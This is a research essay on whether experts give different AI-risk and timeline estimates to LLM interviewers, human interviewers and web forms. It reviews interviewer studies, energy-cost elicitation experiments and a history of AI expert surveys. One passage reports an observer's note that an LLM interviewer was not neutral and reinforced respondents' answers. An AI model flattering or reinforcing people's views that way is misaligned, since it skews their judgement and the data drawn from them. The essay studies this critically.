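Since 2023 researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to conduct interviews. A researcher writes the main questions and some instructions, and the model words the follow-ups based on the respondent's answers. Using the same model for every interview seems to solve the problem of interviewer variance, but any slant the model has then affects every answer and can't be detected from the data.

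Models differ as interviewers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested their instructions for interviews about migration policy on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When GPT-5 came out shortly before fieldwork, they tried the same instructions on it, but it asked too many follow-up questions, lost focus and made the interviews much too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Two expert surveys could therefore get different results because they used different models, or the same product a year apart, just as they could with different human interviewers.

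The most direct comparison of AI and human interviewers is small, with 41 interviews in the analysis. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a language model or one of two human interviewers who had some training. Both kinds of interviewer used the same chat window and the same interview guide, which covered times when the students had needed help with their studies. The students knew which kind they had.

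| | Language model | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Text per interview (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Text per answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Time to write the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| How specific the answers were (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| People who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The model drew out 65% more text because it typed faster and so asked more than twice as many questions. The differences in length per answer and in specificity could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that human interviewers get answers up to 0.7 points more specific. Guven and colleagues ran a small model on their own computers, much weaker than the leading models in 2026, so a stronger one would probably do better. They also point out that typing handicaps human interviewers, who in person could build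 trust through tone of voice.

The most interesting result for surveys of experts is that only people talking to the model skipped questions, 22 times in all, although everyone had a skip button. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that the students treated the chat more like a form, or that they got tired of the model's constant follow-ups. If politeness is the reason, an expert with no real estimate of AI risk may find it easier to decline when a machine asks. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites work by Kaiyrbekov and colleagues in which people left fewer questions unanswered with a language model on the phone than on a web form. So a machine interviewer may fall between a person and a form, like the automated phone system in the study of university graduates. This is a guess from two studies of different people and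 different systems.

There is hardly any good evidence on whether people are franker with a language model. Most researchers have asked respondents how they felt. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most people said they were at least as comfortable with an AI phone interviewer as with a human on topics such as money and crime. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found that 5 of 15 people felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. But people can also put in less effort when nobody seems to be watching, and one participant in that study saw no need to go deeper into the answers.

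Respondents can also feel comfortable without being candid. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) acknowledges that its questionnaire supports claims about how the interview felt but not about how accurate or complete the answers were. Repeating the experiment with the graduates' academic records, with a language model as one of the interviewers, would settle the matter. Until then, the case that people are more candid with a language model rests mostly on analogy with older automated systems.

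In a web survey experiment with 1,800 people, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) had chatbots ask for more information when someone answered an open question. The published version, *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), reports more detailed and informative answers than web forms produced, but a slightly worse experience for respondents. Wuttke and colleagues found that people who completed an interview with a model rated it at least as highly as a standard questionnaire on most points and felt that it captured their views much better, though many said they would prefer the questionnaire next time. The ratings also leave out everyone who gave up. Of the 1,039 people who started, only 571 were included in the analysis. About a quarter of those who started were lost because of a clumsy system for matching records, and many others abandoned the interview, especially if they had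 to speak rather than type.

### Does the machine change the answer?

An interviewer who asks people to explain an opinion may change that opinion. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,243 Americans and two questions: whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally, and whether higher tariffs are good for the country. One group only picked an answer on a seven-point scale. Two more groups picked an answer and then explained it, one in reply to a fixed "why" question and the other in a short interview with a language model. A fourth group had the interview before picking an answer, and a fifth had only the interview.

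People who talked to the model first were more supportive of letting immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale. There was no such shift on tariffs. Austin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The model may have leaned one way, or thinking aloud about immigration may have led people to sympathetic reasons they wouldn't otherwise have considered.

The interview also made answers less stable. Austin and colleagues asked the same two questions again later in the survey. People who had discussed their answer with the model were more likely to change it than people who had only picked an answer, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 points on tariffs. The fixed "why" question had about half that effect. On average, the changes moved answers about 0.05 points towards the ends of the scale, which is too little to matter in practice.

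This experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show that the machine was the cause. A person asking the same follow-up questions might have had the same effect or a bigger one. The experiment does show that an estimate given at the end of an AI interview may differ from one the same person would have typed into a form, and that asking for the number before the conversation avoids part of the problem.

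Language models also tend to reinforce respondents' answers, which survey organisations train human interviewers not to do. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), an earlier test of the method, an observer wrote that the model did not seem neutral, and that it stressed the respondent's answers and even added points to the argument. This is one person's note, but a model that summarised why an expert's estimate of catastrophe was reasonable would make the expert less likely to reconsider it, whether the estimate was 20% or 1%.

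### When an AI asks about the danger of AI

No one seems to have compared the risk estimates AI experts give to a machine with those they give to a person or a form. The closest work is Anthropic's use of its model, Claude, to interview people about AI. In a first test, Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, about AI in their work. It then ran a much larger study, described in *What 81,000 people*. According to Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (2026), that study covered 159 countries and 70 languages.

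Anthropic lists as a limitation of the first test that participants knew an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed what they said or how willing they were to talk. Survey researchers call it a demand effect when respondents shape their answers around what they think the researcher hopes to find. The size of any such effect is unknown because there was no human interviewer for comparison. Participants did tell Claude unflattering things about AI. One fact-checker described keeping quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and a voice actor said that parts of the profession had essentially died. But 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as helping them rather than doing tasks for them, while the two were about equally common in Anthropic's records of real conversations with Claude. The two groups of people differed, so this gap can't show that anyone misreported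 how they use AI.

The rest is inference, and it supports predictions in both directions. White voters in Virginia expressed more support for a black candidate when the interviewer was black, and people may be similarly reluctant to tell an AI interviewer that AI is dangerous. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported in 1999 that people rated a computer more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. If this holds for AI researchers, they would give lower risk estimates to a language model than to a form. But they know that the model has no feelings to hurt, which could weaken the effect, and a conversation with a capable AI about extinction might bring the danger to mind and raise their estimates.

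An AI interviewer's performance, unlike a human's, is also evidence about the question it is asking. On the first day of Guven and colleagues' experiment, their model repeated its questions and in one interview produced long, irrelevant passages. An expert who has just sat through that might give a later date for when AI will outperform people at every task, and a sharp, fluent interviewer could lead to an earlier one. The effect is probably small for researchers who work with the best models every day, and larger for those in other branches of AI who rarely use them.

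It may also matter who built the interviewer, since a model from an AI company brings the company's name into the conversation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a language model persuaded people less if they had read a warning that it favoured the other party. An expert who suspects a company's model of playing down the risk, or of playing it up to make the product sound powerful, might compensate by answering more extremely, or might not take the interview seriously. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists the effect of antipathy towards AI as an open question even for ordinary surveys. Antipathy is probably stronger among people who think AI could kill everyone, and if they decline the interview more often than their colleagues do, that alone will lower the average estimate.

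Finally, an AI interview can feel more private than it is. One participant in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* called the exchange "more anonymous", but an interview by a language model leaves a complete transcript, while a web form may keep only a number. Anthropic published the transcripts of its first test, with the participants' consent, and told participants in the following pilot that it would also use their answers to improve its models. Guven and colleagues kept their model on their own machines to protect the students, and withheld even basic facts about them because a few details would nearly identify each person. AI research is also a small field, so a transcript in which someone explains a 30% estimate by describing unpublished work at a particular laboratory would nearly identify the speaker, and an AI researcher is likely to realise this before answering.

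## Do experts forecast differently in person than online?

Energy researchers have come closest to answering this question, because they ask specialists to forecast a technology's progress, with some doing so in person and others online. They use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from specialists. Each expert gives three figures instead of one best guess. For the cost of solar power in 2030, the 10th percentile (P10) is the best case, and the expert sees only a 10% chance that the real cost will be lower. The real cost is equally likely to be above or below the 50th percentile (P50). The 90th percentile (P90) is the worst case, with only a 10% chance that the real cost will be higher.

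These forecasts resemble AI timelines more than extinction probabilities, because they concern how fast a technology will improve over a decade or two. Experts can't look the answer up in either case. But few people would think less of an engineer for predicting that solar panels will stay expensive, so social desirability bias is probably weak. Any mode effect is more likely to come from how an interviewer changes an expert's thinking.

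### Sixteen studies of energy costs

*Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) pooled 16 elicitations, ten in person and six online. In them, 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture at power plants.

To compare technologies with very different costs, they defined an expert's uncertainty range as

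(P90 − P10) / P50

An expert who gives 6, 10 and 16 cents per kilowatt-hour has a range of (16 − 6) / 10 = 1. One who gives 8, 10 and 12 cents has a range of 0.4 and is much more confident.

They then fitted a regression to the logarithm of this range to estimate the effect of answering in person, holding constant the technology, the expert's employer (university, company or public body), the region (Europe or the United States) and the level of public research funding that the expert had to assume. The coefficient for answering in person was 0.288, which means that the ranges were 33% wider (e^0.288 = 1.33). The survey mode seemed to matter more than the expert's background, since academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of industry experts and Europeans' were about 12% narrower than Americans'.

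The second finding was that experts gave lower best-case costs in person, at least for three of the five technologies.

| Technology | Experts in person | Experts online | Range in person | Best-case cost in person (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16 | 55 | 58% wider | 2.0 lower |
| Solar | 34 | 9 | 37% wider | 8.5 lower |
| Biofuels | 18 | 8 | 40% wider* | 1.6 lower |
| Biomass electricity | 20 | 7 | 8% wider* | 0.7 higher* |
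| Carbon capture | 3 | 8 | 87% wider | 0.4 lower* |

*Could be due to chance at the usual 5% threshold.

Reading the last column as dollars per kilowatt-hour is a judgement, but the figures make sense in that unit. Nemet and colleagues label these results as logarithms too, which would make the solar effect a drop of about 8%, not 8.5 cents. But high research funding would then cut the best-case cost of solar power by only 3%, while a separate analysis of much the same solar data found a cut of at least a third. The average best-case cost across all five technologies was 5.8 cents, so 8.5 cents is a very large difference.

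A wider range also doesn't have to mean more doubt, because the range is the gap between the best and worst case divided by the median. If an expert who would have said 5, 10 and 15 cents takes 2 cents off each figure, the range rises from 1 to 1.25, although the gap is still 10 cents. Something like this seems to have happened with biofuels. The supplementary tables of the working-paper version show that experts in person were more optimistic and only slightly less sure, with the best case, the median and the worst case all lower by between 1.2 and 1.6 cents.

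Nemet and colleagues conclude that interviews widen the range by making experts think of technological possibilities rather than obstacles. That explanation fits solar power and biofuels but not nuclear power, where the worst case in the same supplementary tables is 6.9 cents higher in person, a much bigger change than the 2-cent drop in the best case.

### Harvard against everyone else

The research teams chose one survey mode for each study instead of assigning experts to modes at random. There were only four teams: Harvard, the University of Massachusetts, Carnegie Mellon, and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), an Italian research foundation. Harvard ran all five of its studies online, and the only other online study was FEEM's on nuclear power. For the other four technologies, every online study was Harvard's, so a difference between online and in-person estimates could come from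 differences between Harvard and the other teams.

Anything peculiar to Harvard's studies would therefore look like an effect of answering online. In its solar study, for example, Harvard asked experts for ten separate components, such as the price, efficiency and lifetime of the panels, and calculated the cost of electricity from their answers. FEEM asked its solar experts for that cost directly. Experts who go through a technology part by part may well forecast more cautiously, whether they answer online or in person. The Massachusetts team instead asked how likely the technology was to reach certain goals and converted the answers into percentiles.

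The regression also overstates how firm the result is. It puts the probability of seeing such a difference in ranges by chance at about 1 in 10,000, but it treats each expert as a separate test. Mode varied only between studies, so there are at most 16 separate tests, and fewer if studies by the same team tend to resemble each other. The same problem arises when one interviewer questions many people, because extra respondents then add little information.

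The meaning of "in person" also varied. In Carnegie Mellon's nuclear study, the experts filled in a paper form during a meeting, so they were completing a self-administered questionnaire with a researcher nearby, not really being interviewed.

### Solar and nuclear power separately

Before the pooled analysis, the same researchers had studied two of the technologies separately. In *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues combined five solar elicitations, three in person and two online. These covered 65 experts, 39 of whom were in the main models. Median cost estimates were about 60% lower in person, and the best-case and worst-case estimates were lower too. The ranges were wider in person when the researchers sorted funding into low, medium and high, but not when they used the actual amounts.

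The 60% gap is probably too large for survey mode to explain all of it. Only the in-person studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so the regression can't separate the effect of mode from that of publication. Verdolini and colleagues doubt that publication matters, because the research teams said their reasons for not publishing were unrelated to the results. They still call for randomised experiments and warn against treating their own findings as definitive.

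*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three studies with 67 experts. Only Carnegie Mellon's 12 experts took part in person, and they supplied 3% of the estimates. Median costs showed no clear difference, but the ranges were about a third narrower in person, the opposite of the later finding. The paper gives 40% because it reads the logarithm directly as a percentage. The difference in ranges could be due to chance, and it changed sign when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between individual experts.

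Nuclear ranges went from a third narrower in person in 2013 to 58% wider in 2016. The main change to the in-person data was the addition of four experts from the Massachusetts study. One put the worst case at 80 cents per kilowatt-hour, and another gave a median of 78 cents and a worst case of $1.65. The dataset's chart of nuclear costs stops at 35 cents. Nemet and colleagues report that their results are similar without the Massachusetts studies. That may be true of the pooled figure, but for nuclear power, leaving those studies out brings back the 12 people behind the 2013 result. The statistical model also changed, but the nuclear finding probably depends heavily on the four added experts.

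The 33% figure is an average of results that don't agree very well, possibly because the effect differs between technologies. Verdolini and colleagues suggest that solar experts who have to explain themselves start thinking about breakthroughs, whereas one would expect the same conversation to bring up obstacles in other fields. If they are right, an interview brings out whatever the expert finds easiest to imagine when pressed, so it doesn't push forecasts in a fixed direction. For AI researchers, the easiest thing to imagine could be either a sudden advance or a shortage of chips.

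### The case for meeting the expert

Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon, whose group ran two of the in-person studies, is among the best-known advocates of face-to-face elicitation. *Uncertainty* (1990), the handbook he wrote with Max Henrion, describes interview procedures that share roughly the same five steps. The interviewer explains why the question matters and looks for reasons the expert might be biased, defines the quantity precisely, and warns the expert about common errors of judgement. The interviewer then asks for probabilities and checks that they are consistent with each other.

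A web form can present all five steps, but it can't check whether the expert has understood them. An interviewer can spend longer on the warnings and ask follow-up questions, such as what would have to happen for the cost to fall below the expert's "best case". The statistician Robert Winkler argued early in the method's history that experts have no ready-made probability distribution to extract. If he was right, the questioning helps to create the forecast. In *Facing the experts*, Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2014) add that an interview lets the analyst learn what the expert meant. They also see advantages in a web survey, where a motivated expert can take as long as necessary, look things up and ask colleagues.

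Harvard's online nuclear study tried to reduce experts' overconfidence without an interviewer. It showed them a chart of how badly physicists had judged the error in their own measurements of the speed of light. It asked for the 90th and 10th percentiles before the median, so that the median wouldn't act as an anchor, and took the experts through six steps of imagining how the truth could lie outside their range. Nemet and colleagues take the narrower online ranges as a sign that such tools still can't replace a trained interviewer who won't accept a glib answer.

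Nemet and colleagues offer another explanation for wider ranges in person. Experts willing to give up an afternoon for an interview may already have had a broader view of the uncertainty. If so, the difference is a selection effect, and the same expert would give the same range on an online form.

A third possibility, which they don't discuss, is that experts want to seem open-minded. An interviewer who explains that experts are usually overconfident and then asks whether the cost could be lower still has made it fairly obvious which answer would please them. Some experts will widen their range out of politeness, which is a demand effect. Harvard's online tutorial hinted at the same answer, but no interviewer was there to see how the expert responded.

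If interviewers' probing produces the wider ranges, they contain information that the form missed and should include the true value more often. If experts widen their ranges to be polite, the ranges will also include the true value more often because they are wider, but the extra width will have little to do with how uncertain each question is. If the difference comes from who was recruited, a web survey could get the same ranges by recruiting the same people. The energy studies can't distinguish between these explanations, because each expert answered in only one mode and the teams recruited separately.

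### Asking the same questions both ways

Baker and colleagues asked experts how much energy six carbon capture technologies would use in 2025 under three policy scenarios. They interviewed 15 experts, 13 in person and two by phone, and put the same questions to others on the web. The results differed between the modes, but it was unclear which was better.

The two groups also came from different places, with nearly all the interviewees American and ten of the 12 specialists who completed the web survey European. The team had invited 236 specialists to the web survey, and the 5% who finished it without anyone chasing them may be unusually keen or opinionated, since it was demanding. The comparison can't separate the effect of survey mode from the effect of who took part, and the team called it exploratory.

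Baker, Cruickshank and colleagues (2019) then ran an experiment, described in *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*. They randomly assigned students at the University of Massachusetts to an interview, in which 39 took part, or a web survey, in which 34 did. The students stood in for experts by forecasting things they knew about, such as the wait for a lift in the main library or the audience for the season premiere of *Game of Thrones*. Each gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for 20 quantities that the researchers expected to measure soon afterwards. One interviewer, a former schoolteacher trained in elicitation, did all the interviews. She asked participants to think of ways the answer could fall below their lowest figure, which should lead them to give wider ranges.

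Interviewing in person made no visible difference to the width of the students' ranges. On the seven questions that could be compared, the average range, again divided by the median, was 0.82 in person and 0.86 online. If interviews widened ranges by 33%, the in-person figure would have been about 1.14. By the usual calculation, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.14, which rules out an effect of that size. The true margin is larger because each student's seven answers are related, but it would have to be more than twice as large to be consistent with a 33% widening.

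| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Average range | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| True value outside the student's 90% range | 55% | 51% |
| Median time taken | 90 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Took part, of those scheduled or sent a link | 87% | 72% |

A well-judged 90% range misses the truth 10% of the time, but the second row of the table shows that the students' ranges missed it about half the time in both modes. An hour and a half with a trained interviewer did not measurably reduce their overconfidence. Overall accuracy was also about the same. The online group did better on the *Game of Thrones* question, where it had an interactive chart, and the interviewed group did better on a YouTube question that needed some arithmetic.

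In eight of the other 13 questions, the true value lay outside the scale that the web form first showed. Students could extend the scale, but most evidently took it as a hint, and their answers were much less accurate than those given in interviews or on questions with a suitable scale. Two more questions failed because of software faults, one because the wording differed between modes, and two because the researchers never found out the true answer. Leaving out the badly scaled questions allows a fair test of an interviewer's presence, but it also removes the cases in which the web form did worst. Baker and colleagues point out that in a real elicitation nobody would have known to discard them. A web form about AI timelines whose scale starts in 2035 could distort answers in the same way, and the error would go unnoticed for years.

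The experiment is the best evidence that survey mode alone has little effect on ranges. But it tested students forecasting a queue for a lift, not AI researchers forecasting the automation of all work. The questions were short-term and familiar, so an interviewer may have had little to draw out. The energy studies asked real experts hard questions, but couldn't separate the effect of mode from other differences. It is therefore reasonable to expect an effect smaller than 33%, and possibly none.

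### Which forecasts came closer to the truth?

Wider ranges are an improvement only if the narrower ones were too narrow, as they were in energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared past forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019. Simple formulas that extrapolate cost declines over time, or with the amount of a technology installed worldwide, did better than the experts. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, quotes Rupert Way as saying that the experts' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much less likely than the formulas' to contain the observed cost. Every method underestimated progress for nearly all the technologies.

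*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power costs also fell far more in the five years after a 2015 survey than the experts had predicted. By 2020, experts expected future costs to be 50% lower than the 2015 experts had. The 2015 survey was online and had no in-person group, so we can't tell whether interviews would have produced better forecasts.

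Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how accurate in-person and online energy forecasts were. There is an indirect argument for interviews in solar power, where experts interviewed in person forecast lower costs and gave wider ranges than those surveyed online. Those forecasts should have been more accurate if experts generally underestimated progress and were overconfident. But this is weak support for interviewing as a method, because a team that happened to recruit solar enthusiasts would have done just as well, and interviewed experts who forecast lower costs for a technology that then became more expensive would have done worse.

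### Evidence from other fields

Comparisons of this kind are rare outside energy. Baker and colleagues describe theirs as the first large controlled experiment on the question. They cite one earlier small study that asked experts a single question, either in person or through an emailed spreadsheet, and found only minor differences. In infectious disease and marine ecology, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) showed that question format affects how overconfident experts are, but that is a framing effect, not a mode effect. Whether climate scientists or doctors would forecast differently in person is unknown.

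Surveys of the public sometimes ask for numbers that nobody can check. In contingent valuation, economists ask people how much they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner river. Baker and colleagues reviewed studies comparing interviews with self-administered surveys in this field and in public health. They found that mode can affect the quality of the answers, but the studies disagree on which mode is better. They also noticed that researchers can interpret response times either way. One study found that web respondents took longer overall and concluded that the web was more demanding, while another found that they were quicker and concluded that they weren't paying attention.

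In *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*, Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2015) discuss 13 energy surveys that disagreed about which technologies would benefit most from research. They see possible value in using several methods, since there is no clear evidence against any one of them.

### What a wider range would do to an AI timeline

A 33% change in the width of a forecast range can greatly change the estimated chance of something happening soon. Suppose an AI researcher filling in a web form gives a median of 15 years until AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 10th percentile of 8 years. Suppose also that the forecast is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for waiting times because they can't be negative and can be very long.

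In a lognormal forecast, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. Here that ratio is 15 / 8 = 1.875, so the 90th percentile is 15 × 1.875, or about 28.1 years. The uncertainty range is (28.1 − 8) / 15 = 1.34. The 10th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(1.875) / 1.28 = 0.49. On the log scale, five years is ln(15 / 5) / 0.49 = 2.24 standard deviations below the median, which gives a 1.3% chance of arrival within five years.

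Suppose that a meeting with an interviewer would have widened the range by 33%, to 1.78, without changing the median. If r is the new factor, the range is r − 1/r, which equals 1.78 when r is 2.23. The 10th percentile falls to 6.7 years and the 90th rises to 33. The standard deviation becomes 0.63, so five years is only 1.75 standard deviations below the median. The chance of arrival within five years triples to 4.0%, although the researcher's headline date is unchanged.

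The other energy results would have quite different effects.

| Effect of meeting an interviewer | P10, P50, P90 (years) | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as with the students | 8, 15, 28 | 1.3% | 20% | 8% |
| Range 33% wider, as in the pooled energy studies | 6.7, 15, 33 | 4.0% | 26% | 13% |
| Range a third narrower, as in the 2013 nuclear study | 9.7, 15, 23 | Under 0.1% | 12% | 2% |
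| All figures 60% lower, like the solar medians | 3.2, 6, 11 | 36% | 85% | Under 0.1% |

The last row illustrates that a shift in the median matters far more than a change in width, though a shift that large is not expected. The extra width could also fall entirely on the early side, which is roughly how Nemet and colleagues interpret their result. With the median and the 90th percentile fixed, a 33% wider range would move the 10th percentile down to about 16 months. If the forecast below the median keeps a lognormal shape, the chance of arrival within five years would then be about 28%. Few researchers who had just typed "8 years" would say that, so the 33% can't apply mechanically to a forecast that is already wide. The average range in the energy data was 0.87, compared with 1.34 for this researcher.

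The calculation also assumes that the interviewer asks for percentiles and challenges them. Journalists and podcast hosts usually ask for a single date, and few then ask what would have to happen for AI to arrive in half that time. If the range widens because of probing, an ordinary interview about AI would leave it as narrow as a form does, and might well record no range at all.

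## How have AI risk and timeline estimates been collected?

Almost every published set of AI risk estimates or timelines comes from a questionnaire that experts completed without an interviewer. Interviewers have also questioned AI researchers, often only a couple of dozen at a time, but mostly to collect their reasoning, so there are very few interviewer-administered estimates for comparison. The questionnaires differ a lot in their recipients and question wording, and some of the resulting gaps in the estimates are larger than any interviewer would plausibly cause.

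### From conference polls to mass emails

The British AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest well-known survey in 1972, polling 67 British and American computer scientists. Most thought a computer with the intelligence of an adult human was at least 20 years away. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. Roughly half called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

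Polls became common again in the 2000s, mainly at conferences. At Dartmouth College in 2006, the organisers asked attendees when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. At a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, the median attendee put the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 5%. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and most of them expected human-level AI within decades. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at another Oxford meeting in 2011 and got a median date of 2050 for human-level AI.

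These results differ mainly because the conferences attract different people. Few people who think AGI is impossible would attend a conference about building it. Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in 2012 and 2013 by surveying four groups: attendees of two sets of conferences, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies.

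AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, recruited by email instead of surveying conference audiences. It contacted authors from two machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from five conferences and a journal in 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and reached 18,459 working email addresses. In a pilot, people offered $50 replied much more often than people offered nothing, and the researchers then paid everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people reached, 15% answered, taking about 16 minutes.

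Each researcher got a private link and a promise that the published results would be anonymised. The answers were confidential but not anonymous, because the team had to know whom to pay. AI Impacts put most questions to a random fraction of respondents to keep the survey short. Interviewers were involved only in the design, when AI Impacts tested new questions by having researchers talk through their answers aloud.

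Other teams have used the email method for different questions. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. Severin Field's survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, was partly about how well they knew the ideas behind AI safety. In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey than any of AI Impacts', described in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

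The Forecasting Research Institute prefers to question the same people repeatedly. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an online contest, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) discussed their estimates and revised them. Since 2025 it has surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include economists and computer scientists.

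*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers people invited to a summit on existential security. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers on whether to slow down.

In the table, "unnamed" means that the published results don't link an answer to a person. Any date given is the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, as each survey defined it.

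| Year | Who asked | Who answered | How | Attribution | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 computer scientists | Poll | Unnamed | Mostly 20 years or more |
| 2006 | Dartmouth conference | Attendees | Conference poll | Unnamed | 41% over 50 years, 41% never |
| 2008 | Oxford catastrophe conference | Attendees | Conference poll | Unnamed | 5% extinction by 2100 |
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | 21 AGI conference attendees | Questionnaire | Unnamed | Mostly within decades |
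| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 conference attendees | Questionnaire | Unnamed | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 people from four groups | Questionnaire | Unnamed | 2040–2050; 1 in 3 chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 authors | Web form | Unnamed | 2061; 5% extremely bad |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 authors | Web form | Unnamed | 2% extremely bad |
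| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 authors | Web form | Unnamed | 2060; 5% extremely bad |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | Specialists and 88 superforecasters | Online tournament with discussion | Unnamed | Extinction by 2100: AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 authors | Web form | Unnamed | 2047; 5% extremely bad |
| 2024 | UCL | 4,260 researchers | Web form | Unnamed | 54% see more benefits than risks |
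| 2025 (published) | Field | 111 experts | Questionnaire | Unnamed | 78% say AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | Monthly web survey | Unnamed | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
| 2026 | Summit on existential security | 59 safety leaders | Questionnaire | Published with consent | Views on risk, dates and priorities |
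| 2026 | Reported by Sandle | AI researchers | Survey | Unnamed | More than half would slow or stop frontier AI |

### Comparing the rows

The table doesn't isolate the effect of survey mode, because the surveys also differ in when they ran and whom they asked. The conference polls predate the deep-learning boom and surveyed attendees. The mass emails began in 2016 and went to published authors, and the panels came later, with hand-picked members. The forecast was 2050 in the 2011 conference poll and 2047 in the 2023 web form, which was sent by email. This three-year difference can't be attributed to survey mode alone, because the two surveys were also separated by 12 years of progress and used different respondents and a different definition of human-level AI.

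Results vary even when the mode stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used a web form, drew on the same two conferences as AI Impacts and asked about the same five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 2% in 2019, while AI Impacts got 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Comparing surveys like these could not isolate a mode effect of three points.

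The safety leaders' survey came more than two years after AI Impacts' 2023 survey, covered people who work on existential risk, and set the bar for advanced AI at 90% where AI Impacts had said "every task". The organisers also circulated memos before the summit. When a commenter suspected that the memos had shaped the answers, the reply was that some attendees had probably been influenced, but that many had thought about the questions long before and had probably answered before reading the memos. A gap between these leaders and ordinary AI researchers could therefore come largely from who the leaders are and what they had read.

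### The newest estimates

The table's entries up to 2023 are best read as historical. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Katja Grace was still promising the results "soon" in its *FAQ*. Grace's widely quoted 5% therefore describes what researchers thought less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

The most recent dates come from the standing panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panel members had to assume that this would happen by 2100, which makes the dates earlier. The Institute also repeated a question from the panel's first survey in summer 2025, so it can see whether the same people have changed their minds. The 2022 tournament also allowed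 this comparison while it lasted, but AI Impacts contacts a new list of authors for each survey.

The panel's dates are probably too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, years earlier than the median expert had forecast. The Institute had found a similar pattern in earlier work.

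The survey that Sandle reports shows researchers' unease more directly, but it measures what people want, not what they expect. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may favour a pause because the expected death toll is still large, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose a pause as unworkable. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 report by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, comes closer to measuring both. Of the national-security experts it surveyed, 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above their own threshold. They aren't AI researchers, though, so their answers can't update AI Impacts' figures.

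### Asking for a year or for a probability

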